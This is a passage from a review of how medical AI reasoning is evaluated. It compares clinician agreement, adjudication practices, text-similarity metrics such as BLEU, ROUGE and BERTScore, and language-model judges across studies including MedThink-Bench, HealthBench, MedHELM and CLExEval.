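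Clearer criteria should settle many disputes like those in ClinConsensus. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting graded scales into yes/no items improved agreement, as it did in the CheckEval experiment. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared two AI systems with primary care physicians in simulated consultations. When a second actor played the same patient, case-specific checklists generally ranked the systems and physicians more consistently than broad ratings did, although only ten scenarios were repeated.

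HealthBench suggests this approach has limits. Its criteria were already yes/no questions, but physicians still disagreed on 19% to 30% of cases across its seven groups of criteria.

Adding detail to the cases is probably the easiest improvement, since one sentence can remove a source of disagreement. But real patients leave things out, and a review with only complete cases can't test how a model handles missing information. A team should keep some incomplete cases and write criteria that specify how a good answer deals with what is missing.

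Adding reviewers reduces the effect of random slips, and a third reviewer breaks ties. Extra reviewers help much less when panel members interpret an unclear criterion differently, because the majority rating then mainly reflects whichever interpretation is more common on the panel.

### The case for adjudication

Adjudication gives a team one reference label per output, which the team needs to calculate an error rate or check an automated metric. It can also correct reviewers' mistakes. The best test of an adjudicated label is whether a second panel, working separately, would reach the same one.

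In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) ran this test on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image. Members first read it alone, then discussed disagreements anonymously in writing. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers, one from each panel, and between the two panels.

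| Finding | Single readers | Panels, majority vote | Panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion was clearly better than a simple vote for identifying fractures and fluid. Fractures are easy to miss but hard to deny once someone points them out. For the other four findings, discussion added little to the vote. After discussing one image of a possible collapsed lung, one panel decided that the lung had collapsed and the other decided that it had not.

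Reasoning traces probably contain both kinds of dispute. Anyone can check a misquoted laboratory value against the case, but whether a step was necessary is more a matter of judgment. In *MiraMind* (2025), two evaluators of 100 mental health reasoning traces agreed on 83% to 92% of judgments, depending on the question, with more borderline cases when they judged whether each step was needed. They settled their differences by discussion, but with only one pair of evaluators, the study can't show whether another pair would have reached the same decisions.

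Adjudicating only the disagreements misses errors that every reviewer overlooked. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) therefore had medical experts adjudicate passages that a model judge had flagged as well as those that human reviewers disputed. Measured against the experts' final labels, a single first-pass reviewer caught only 21% of the errors. The first-pass reviewers included students and AI researchers as well as medical professionals, so a panel of clinicians might do better.

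However, the adjudicators were not a reliable final authority. Two medical experts adjudicated the same 114 passages and agreed on 81%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 passages and no error in 2. Only 15% of their "no error" verdicts were shared by the other expert. The experts also saw the earlier reviewers' comments and sometimes changed their minds afterwards. Such comments can draw attention to real mistakes or, if they are wrong but persuasive, mislead the adjudicator.

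### The case against it

Adjudication can also turn one senior person's opinion into the reference, sometimes by explicit rule. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, a study of dust-related lung disease, the most experienced reader's classification stood whenever three readers differed widely. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), one senior haematologist settled every disagreement about patients' records, but the study also sorted the disagreements by whether they would have changed a clinical decision. More reviews should do this.

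Training can also raise agreement. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* reports kappas of about 0.9 between two eye specialists in training after eight consensus meetings, with a senior specialist resolving their differences each week. The two may have become more accurate, or they may have learned what the senior specialist would say. The same uncertainty applies to QUEST's repeated training rounds.

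Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that some disagreements should not be settled. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Single-rater ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention deficit disorder.

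Agreement was lowest on whether a response set proper boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. This psychiatrist explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues see both views as legitimate clinical philosophies, and argue that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to abandon their own.

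They are right that averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a score that neither psychiatrist holds, but this example supports their view less than it seems to. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether each response contained the reminder if asked directly. They disagreed about whether a response needs one, which is a policy decision for the people responsible for the product. Splitting the item would have removed much of the disagreement without anyone changing their mind. The study also had only three psychiatrists, who described their philosophies after rating, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement those philosophies explain.

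### Keeping the spread of ratings

A team can keep both a single reference and the original ratings. It can adjudicate mistakes of fact, leave differences of clinical judgement open, and publish every first-round score beside the final label. For this, raters must score separately before any discussion, which *Are two readers more reliable than one?*, a study of neck scans, also recommends. Anonymous written discussion, as in the X-ray study, makes it harder for a senior colleague to win an argument by rank.

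The spread of clinicians' ratings is itself useful. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a two-to-one vote carries different information from a unanimous one, and describes metrics that can use the proportion of votes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) warns that majority voting can override valid minority views. Suppose three clinicians read 100 traces, and on 30 of them exactly one clinician reports a dangerous step. A majority vote would mark none of those 30 as dangerous, but the original ratings would show the team which traces to check.

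## Expert ratings compared with answer accuracy and text similarity

Clinicians' ratings are noisy, but they are still the standard for judging automated metrics. A metric that tracked them closely enough could save a team most of the time clinicians spend reading. Whether a metric is close enough depends mostly on the task and on how the team plans to use the scores.

### How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore work

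Suppose an expert's reference reads "The fever suggests bacterial pneumonia" and a model writes "The fever suggests viral pneumonia". Four of the five words match, but the patient could go without antibiotics because of the mistake.

The form of ROUGE given in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) divides the number of matches by the length of the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, so the wrong sentence scores 4/5. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The wrong sentence contains two of the reference's four pairs, so it scores 2/4. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "the fever suggests pneumonia", so the score is 4/5.

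BLEU starts from the model's text and asks how much of it appears in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of the model's single words that match, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and so on. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 unless the model's text is shorter than the reference. It is then e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the model's text. If only single words and pairs are counted, the wrong sentence scores √(4/5 × 2/4), or 0.63. The usual version also counts three- and four-word sequences, and no four-word sequence matches here, so the score would be 0. Developers use a smoothed variant for single sentences to avoid this.

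A correct paraphrase can score lower than the wrong sentence. "His high temperature points to a lung infection caused by bacteria" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on all of these measures.

Text similarity scores can also fail to reflect changes in meaning caused by word order. Lin (2004), who devised ROUGE, gives the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, although the second reverses who kills whom. ROUGE-L does distinguish them, scoring the first 3/4 and the second 2/4.

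BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is designed to match words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The metric then pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the generated text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages those similarities to get recall (R). Pairing each word in the generated text with the most similar word in the reference gives precision (P), and the final score is usually 2PR / (P + R).

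"Temperature" can therefore count as a partial match for "fever". But "bacterial" and "viral" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably similar too. If that pair had a similarity of 0.85 and each of the four unchanged words had a similarity of 0.98, recall would be 0.95, even though the sentence names the wrong kind of infection.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A true paraphrase outscored a false one about 69% of the time with BERTScore and 53% with BLEU, where guessing would give 50%. BERTScore did better, but an error rate of almost a third is high if the swapped words are a drug and its side effect.

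### The MedThink-Bench experiment

Zhou and colleagues compared these metrics with expert ratings of medical reasoning. Ten medical experts selected 500 questions from ten public collections. Two physicians independently annotated the reasoning steps for each question, and a third resolved disagreements. Twelve models answered each question and gave a rationale, and the experts scored each rationale by the share of necessary steps it contained.

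The team also calculated five text-similarity metrics and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the rationales with and without the expert steps. When given the steps, the model received them one at a time and assessed whether the rationale supported each one.

| Method | Correlation with expert scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of models (tau) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 | 9 minutes |
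| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 | Not reported |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 | 52 to 311 minutes |
| Experts | – | – | 3,708 minutes |

The second column gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. The third column gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts agreed on the order of 62 pairs.

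HuatuoGPT-o1-70B took 311 minutes as the judge. GPT-4o-mini, which produced the correlations, took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents. Neither time includes the physicians' work writing the steps, which is done only once for each question.

Text similarity was a poor measure even for ranking the models. Med42-70B had the lowest expert score of the twelve (0.453) but the highest BERTScore (0.630). Noise in the expert ratings can't explain the mismatch, because scores from the judge with expert steps correlated well with the same ratings.

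Without the steps, the judge scored all twelve models higher than the experts did. Its scores ranged from 0.823 to 0.907, while the experts' ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was weak by the standards of late 2026, so current models might need the steps less.

### How much of the agreement comes from sharing the steps

The correlation of up to 0.87 would be more impressive if the experts and the judge had worked independently. In one passage, the paper describes the experts deciding for themselves how many steps a question needed, but in another it describes them checking whether the rationale contained each annotated step.

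If the second description is right, the experts and the judge answered the same yes/no questions about the same list. The correlation would mostly show that GPT-4o-mini can detect whether a text contains a given idea, which is much easier than judging medical reasoning. Even if the first description is right, the experts probably had much the same steps in mind when they scored the rationales, because they had helped to write those steps.

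The scoring ignores false statements, so a rationale that contained every required step but also a dangerous dosing error could get full marks from both the experts and the judge, and the correlation would be just as high.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can take over checking rationales against a list, but much weaker evidence that the resulting score matches clinicians' opinion of the reasoning. To test that, a team could ask clinicians who had never seen the steps to rate the same rationales for soundness and safety, then correlate the judge's scores with those ratings.

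Checking a list also produces errors. On average, the experts disagreed with about 15% of the judge's positive verdicts, and the judge missed about 16% of what the experts accepted. In one case, the judge gave credit for a tentative line of reasoning that the model later rejected. This kind of mistake could be more common with reasoning models, whose traces often include abandoned ideas.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When ten models judged the rationales of Llama-3.3-70B, the seven larger ones gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while the three small Llama models gave averages between 0.704 and 0.891. Rewording the prompt for GPT-4o-mini made little difference, with scores from 0.538 to 0.567.

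### A task where text similarity did better

The best evidence in favour of text similarity comes from Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*. They collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay, 2,800 answers in all. Three medical students rated each answer on whether it addressed the question, used the evidence in the patient's notes, and used general medical knowledge correctly.

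BERTScore ranked the systems much as the students did on the first of these, with a tau of 0.56, while ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.44. In MedThink-Bench, no text-similarity metric had a tau above 0.

The task probably explains much of the difference. Each system received an excerpt from the notes and had to answer in at most 75 words, citing the sentences it used. Clinicians had written reference answers of the same length from the same excerpt. In one case, a relative asks whether an 88-year-old woman needed the antibiotics she received after a head injury. The notes give one reason, pneumonia seen on a chest X-ray, so almost any good answer has to mention it. Rationales for a hard diagnostic question, by contrast, can follow different lines of reasoning and use different words.

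The study's combined automatic score also varied widely across systems, from 23.8% to 48.5%, and systems are easier to rank when they differ more in quality.

The choice of reference was just as important. When Soni and Demner-Fushman compared the answers with a second reference, made from the essential sentences of the notes plus the patient's question, BERTScore's correlation with the students' ranking became negative and BLEU's tau was −0.39. Many poor answers resembled this reference because they rephrased the notes without answering the question. The pattern reversed for whether an answer used the evidence, where overlap with the notes was the better guide. A metric validated with one reference and one criterion may not work with others.

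The paper's abstract describes the automated rankings as closely matching human ratings, which is too strong. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, and BERTScore's tau of 0.56 means that it ordered about 83 of them differently from the human ratings. A ranking based on only one student's rating per answer had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three. The single rating was one of those three, which raises its tau, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.56 is large.

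*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) reports similar success for text similarity metrics on cone-beam CT reports. BLEU and ROUGE-L had absolute rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 with clinicians' order of preference. Radiology reports tend to use standard phrases, which suits metrics based on word overlap. The paper still describes expert scoring as essential for judging safety and correctness.

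### Ranking models and checking single outputs

Soni and Demner-Fushman found that automated scores agreed better with people's judgments of systems than with their judgments of individual answers. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes how to calculate correlations at each level. For the model-level correlation, a team averages each model's scores over all the cases and correlates the averages. For the output-level correlation, it correlates the models' scores within each case and then averages the results over the cases.

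The table below uses invented scores to illustrate how much expert and automated scores can differ. Each cell gives an expert's score from 1 to 5, followed by an automated score from 0 to 100.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 / 55 | 5 / 55 | 5 / 60 | 1 / 70 | 4 / 60 |
| Model B | 4 / 45 | 1 / 60 | 4 / 45 | 3 / 50 | 3 / 50 |
| Model C | 2 / 40 | 3 / 30 | 1 / 50 | 2 / 40 | 2 / 40 |

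The averages in the last column give a model-level correlation of 1, but the output-level correlation is only 0.13. Within each model, the answer the expert rated lowest got the highest automated score, and the highest score in the table went to an answer the expert rated 1 out of 5. A developer could use this metric to choose model A, but a hospital that used it to decide which answers a doctor should check would leave the worst ones unchecked.

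Real metrics also correlate more strongly with human ratings across systems than for single sentences. Zhang and colleagues report that, for translations from Chinese to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.98 across 14 systems but 0.18 for single sentences. For BERTScore, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.26. The paper uses Pearson's coefficient for systems and Kendall's for sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change of coefficient can't account for most of the difference.

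Averaging over many outputs cancels out random errors, but not errors that consistently favour one model. For example, a model that tends to repeat the details of each case may gain a few points of similarity on every question, and adding questions will not remove that advantage. Such a bias may be why text similarity failed at ranking models on MedThink-Bench, even with 500 questions.

A high model-level correlation can also depend on including some very weak models. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) recalculated ROUGE's correlation with human judgments using only pairs of systems whose automated scores were close, as they often are in practice. Their best estimate was near 0. Developers checking whether a new version of a model reasons slightly better than the last one are usually comparing systems with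 similar scores, so text similarity is unlikely to help them.

### Reasoning scores and answer accuracy

Unlike text similarity, accuracy measures whether the conclusion is correct, regardless of wording. On MedThink-Bench, it correlated moderately with the experts' reasoning scores, at 0.44 on average. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69%, but MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest reasoning score despite an accuracy of 38%.

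Zhou and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the questions had leaked into MedGemma's training data, which should have raised its accuracy. On 200 questions with no sign of leakage, its accuracy fell noticeably but its reasoning score barely changed, so memorised answers don't explain its result. The length of its responses may partly explain it, because a model that writes more has more chances to include each required step.

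*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026) compares reasoning with accuracy on a harder task. Each of its 20 invented blood cancer cases has three rounds, from the first visit to long-term treatment. In each round, a model must request test results and other information one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The study tested 32 models, and its 1,008 R-IDEA scores cover the 17 that returned full reasoning traces.

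Models with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56). With only 17 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. There were clear exceptions, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 8.90 out of 10 for reasoning but had below-median accuracy (56.4%).

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the R-IDEA scores, with only a small human check. Models also graded accuracy, with five copies of GPT-5 Mini voting on each diagnosis, list of alternatives and treatment plan. That grading was checked better, against one haematologist over 1,007 items, with a weighted kappa of 0.80. The 0.56 correlation is therefore between two sets of model-assigned scores and is not direct evidence of how expert ratings relate to accuracy.

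The association between R-IDEA and accuracy scores could be inflated because both give credit for good alternative diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have inflated it by favouring a familiar style when grading, since two of the three models with the highest R-IDEA scores belong to its family. But Claude models also did well on accuracy, and Opus 4.6 came first overall, so their high R-IDEA scores may be deserved.

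About 91% of the traces scored at least 6 out of 10, the threshold for high-quality reasoning, but average accuracy across all 32 models was 56%. Many good traces came with wrong answers because the models had often not requested the tests they needed. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. The share of information a model obtained also correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.69) than its R-IDEA score did.

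A model can therefore reason well from the test results it has and still reach the wrong diagnosis because a decisive test is missing. Clinicians who read only the trace could easily make the same mistake as the R-IDEA judge. They should also see a list of the tests the model could have requested, and rate its choice of tests separately.

The 0.56 correlation is also model-level, so it doesn't show whether a model's higher-scored traces are more likely to have the right diagnosis. A doctor deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs to know that. The team could check this in its existing data by comparing R-IDEA scores for right and wrong diagnoses within each model.

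## Expert ratings compared with language-model judges

A language-model judge can grade thousands of reasoning traces overnight, but its grades are useful only if clinicians would have given similar ones. To check this, a team needs clinicians to grade a sample of the same traces.

### How to test a judge

The clinicians and the language-model judge should use the same rubric, and the same reference answer if there is one. The clinicians should finish rating before they see any of the judge's verdicts. The team then compares the judge's agreement with the clinicians to a human baseline, the clinicians' agreement with one another. A kappa of 0.6 between judge and clinicians would be poor if the clinicians' own kappa were 0.9, but very good if it were 0.4.

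Most studies measure how well a language-model judge agrees with the majority vote or average of several clinicians, which is less noisy than one clinician's rating. Using the agreement between pairs of clinicians as the human baseline then gives the judge an unfair advantage, because both ratings in each pair are noisy.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* reports two measures of agreement, calculated from the same ratings by ten physicians. The average kappa was 0.612 between pairs of physicians and 0.709 between each physician and the majority of the other nine. A language-model judge with a kappa of 0.65 against the majority would look better than a physician by the first figure and worse by the second. The second figure is the fair comparison because it also measures agreement with a majority.

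### Marking short answers

The expert ratings come from MedQADE, a set of 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered every question. Physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician voted on any answer those two left unresolved. Nine language models then marked the same answers, using the same guidelines and reference answers as the physicians.

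Gemini 3 Flash agreed most closely with the physicians, with a kappa of 0.694 against their majority vote on the 200 shared questions. The fair human baseline is 0.709, and the difference is small compared with the judge's 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.75. The other eight judges had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62, so a team cannot assume that another model would agree with physicians as closely.

The task was also much simpler than judging a reasoning trace, because each answer was a word or short term and the judge had no argument to follow. The judge did need medical vocabulary, since the guidelines count "phylloquinone" as correct for vitamin K, for example, and "fat-soluble vitamins" as too vague.

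The median physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% for answers to the easiest questions to 13.7% for answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so they slightly favour the physicians, who were scored only on answers they felt able to mark. However, the team can use abstentions to identify which answers need a specialist, and it got none from Gemini 3 Flash.

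Four of the five judges that had also written answers marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. That is enough to change a ranking, because the two most accurate answering models were only about 9 points apart. The gap may reflect favouritism, but it could also arise if a judge is lenient with every model, or if the same factual error leads a model to give a wrong answer and then mark it correct. The team could distinguish these explanations by comparing each judge's errors, measured against the physicians' labels, on its own answers and on other models' answers. Whatever the cause, a judge from a different family is the safest choice.

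### Judging the interpretation of laboratory reports

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on something closer to medical reasoning. In part of their test set, Med Evidence Bench, a model must interpret a real patient's laboratory report without being told the clinical problem. Physicians wrote yes/no criteria for each report and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other vetted source. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

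Three senior physicians who had not written the criteria marked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses to 159 reports, giving 1,296 verdicts each. They could not see each other's verdicts or those of the language-model judge. The judge had a kappa of 0.861 against their majority vote, and the physicians averaged 0.810. To calculate the physicians' average, the team compared each physician with the other two and asked a fourth physician to decide whenever those two disagreed. This amounts to a majority vote of three other people, so the judge and the physicians were compared with similarly noisy references.

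| Stage of reasoning | Verdicts | Kappa, judge | Kappa, average physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant results | 174 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calculating scores and indices | 120 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Stating the right rule and its source | 318 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Applying that evidence to the patient | 153 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 297 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

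Agreement was lowest on applying evidence, which requires deciding whether a rule fits the patient. One physician's kappa was only 0.48. The language-model judge's higher figure is hard to interpret because a majority vote among people who disagree this often is unreliable. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also caution against reading it as an advantage for automated grading.

The physicians did better than the judge only at the stage of identifying critical errors, such as an altered reported value or a misused threshold. The published figures imply that the physician majority found about 17 such errors and that the judge caught 14 of them. The physicians' lead amounts to one or two verdicts, so it could easily be chance. But 14 out of 17 is compatible with a true detection rate from 57% to 96%, which is too imprecise to rely on for safety.

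This is good evidence that a model can apply detailed criteria about as well as a senior physician. But physicians had already done much of the difficult thinking when they wrote those criteria. They had also used gpt-oss-120b to check the criteria for problems, so the wording may suit that model particularly well. All the responses came from a single model.

### Matching physicians who often disagree

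HealthBench, the set of health conversations described earlier, uses GPT-4.1 as its standard judge. To check the judge fairly, it compares the judge and each physician against the same standard, the labels of individual physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, applies this check to a newer judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B. Over 29,511 cases, Gemma's macro-F1 (the average of agreement on met and unmet criteria) was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

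Whether it is impressive for a judge to beat the 77.5% agreement rate between two physicians depends on why the physicians disagreed so often. If they made independent mistakes, a judge that was always right would agree with any one physician about 87% of the time. If they were evenly divided on some cases and unanimous on the rest, no judge could do better than 77.5%. A judge that scores slightly above the physicians could therefore be far below the best possible score or already at it.

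The judges' lead over physicians is also not consistent. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes a check on 52 of the original English cases, in which the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians scored 0.728. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that HealthBench's judges outperform physicians.

Two judges that both agree reasonably well with physicians can still give very different scores. Gemma-4-31B scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench than GPT-4.1 did in OpenAI's reported results, and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset. On the criteria that physicians had agreed on, it scored the same model 6.4 points lower. Some of this may come from differences in how the two teams ran the model. Even so, comparing scores from different judges is unreliable, and subtracting a constant would not fix the problem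 because the difference changes direction.

*JHealthBench-L* has two sensible safeguards. It excludes any judge whose verdicts stay the same across three runs on fewer than 90% of items. It also reports an answering model's rank under a second judge if the model and the first judge come from the same developer.

### MedHELM's jury and its baseline

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three language models in MedHELM, a suite of tests covering everyday medical work. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rated an output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings. Twenty clinicians rated 56 outputs on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians per output. The table gives intraclass correlations (ICCs) with the clinicians' average, except in the last column, which compares clinicians in pairs.

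| Task | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Clinician pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (31 outputs) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Patients' questions (25 outputs) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The preprint concludes that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians, partly because the jury's 0.47 is higher than the clinicians' 0.43. The same reasoning would make BERTScore, at 0.44, a valid stand-in, although it barely distinguishes "bacterial" from "viral". On clinical notes, the jury did worse than both the clinicians and simple word overlap.

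The human ICC of 0.43 is too low for a fair comparison with the jury's 0.47 because it comes from pairs of clinicians. An ICC of 0.43 for the average of two raters implies a correlation of about 0.27 between two clinicians. Comparing one clinician with the average of two others would raise that correlation to 0.27 / √((1 + 0.27) / 2), or 0.34. On the scale used in the table, this is an ICC of about 0.5, slightly above the jury's. The 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so 56 outputs are too few to show which is better.

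Bedi and colleagues also converted each rater's scores to z-scores before calculating the ICC:

z = (score − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation

This removes differences in leniency. Suppose clinicians give three outputs 2, 3 and 4, and the jury gives them 4, 4.5 and 5. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1, and agreement is perfect, although the clinicians rated the first output poor and the jury rated it good. The preprint describes its ICC as a measure of absolute agreement, but after this step it can only measure whether the jury and the clinicians rank outputs similarly. That is enough for ranking models, but it doesn't support a rule such as releasing any answer the jury scores above 4.

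*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version, acknowledges that the jury's agreement of 0.47 with clinicians may look modest but notes that clinicians agreed with each other no better. This is a fair defence of the jury compared with a single clinician, though it also means that neither is a reliable guide to the quality of a particular output.

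### Strict and lenient reviewers

In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge models' answers to questions about patients' health records, marking each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a clinician's reference. The paper contains two checks against physicians, which differ in what the reviewers knew.

In the larger check, two clinicians marked 100 answers. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with one of them and 0.572 with the other. Basu describes these reviewers as blinded to the model's settings but doesn't mention the judge's verdicts, so they may have seen them. The other check is much better evidence because the paper states that its three physicians did not know the judge's verdicts. They marked 79 answers, and the judge agreed with their majority on 76, a kappa of 0.911.

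The paper compares the judge's 0.911 with a kappa of 0.566 among the three physicians, which again measures agreement between single ratings. If the physicians' mistakes were independent, a fourth physician would probably have reached about 0.7 against the majority. That is still well below 0.911, so the unfair baseline explains only part of the judge's lead.

The two reviewers in the larger check disagreed because they applied different standards. One accepted any answer whose core matched the reference and passed 26% of the answers, while the other required complete agreement and passed 13%. The language-model judge passed 14%. Basu had chosen the strict standard in advance, so the judge suited the study. A team using the lenient standard would have found the same models about twice as accurate and the judge only moderately reliable.

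Basu also had Claude Haiku 4.5 re-mark all 301 of GPT-4o's answers, in case the original judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, favoured an OpenAI model. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini accepted 79 answers and Claude accepted 78, so there was no sign of favouritism. But the two judges disagreed on 33 answers. On the 42 questions that needed three steps of reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy was 24% according to one judge and 14% according to the other.

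### Failures that judges passed

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against model judges. It used 40 published reports of rare diseases, each prepared in five versions: the complete report, the report without the name of the diagnosis, and three with progressively fewer clues. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, each wrote a reasoning trace and a final answer for every version, making 400 outputs.

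Two reviewers scored each output from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- precision of the diagnosis
- reasoning about alternative diagnoses
- use of the evidence in the case
- depth of justification
- completeness without overload
- clinical plausibility
- communication

A panel of two licensed physicians and two senior interns with four and a half years of medical education gave 5,600 scores across 800 readings. The work took about 1,000 hours, including case preparation, or over an hour per reading.

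The reviewers' ICC was 0.802, but the paper doesn't specify which form of ICC it used. The reviewers rated answers to cases that ranged from naming the diagnosis to having few clues left, and such a wide range raises an ICC. Agreement on a single criterion at a single level could be much lower.

GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses were correct for 95% of the complete reports and 32.5% of the sparsest versions. The fall is partly expected because the complete reports contained the answer. For the sparsest versions, the average score for diagnosis was 0.45, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.88 for communication. These outputs are a hard test for a judge because the explanations stayed clear as the diagnoses got worse.

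The team collected 142 failures and gave them to four judges, along with the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as a pass.

| Judge | Failures passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |

In one case, a newborn had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT's final answer placed it further down, in the first part of the intestine. The experts scored the diagnosis 0 and automated judges scored it 1. The judges may have given credit because HuatuoGPT's trace listed the correct diagnosis as plausible before settling on the wrong one.

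GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of the 142 outputs that experts had failed. The abstract calls these outputs "clinically incorrect", but an output counted as a failure if experts scored it 0.25 or lower on any of the seven criteria, so the set includes poor communication and thin justifications as well as wrong diagnoses. It also can't include every wrong diagnosis, because the two models made 186. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses in the set but 97.0% of the failures in reasoning about alternatives. Those percentages would fit, for example, 9 of 58 wrong diagnoses and 32 of 33 failures about alternatives. The overall 47.9% therefore depends heavily on how many failures of each kind were in the set.

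The study doesn't report how often the judges passed sound outputs. A judge that passes half of the failures is still of some use if it passes nearly all of the sound outputs, but if it passes only half of those too, it is no better than chance. HuatuoGPT may give high scores to almost everything. The study also has no human baseline. Because the team selected outputs for their low expert scores, every disagreement counts as the judge's mistake, even where the experts were harsh. Another clinician would probably have passed some of the 142 outputs too, though surely not 97% of those with poor reasoning about alternatives.

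### Why a good judge can still miss failures

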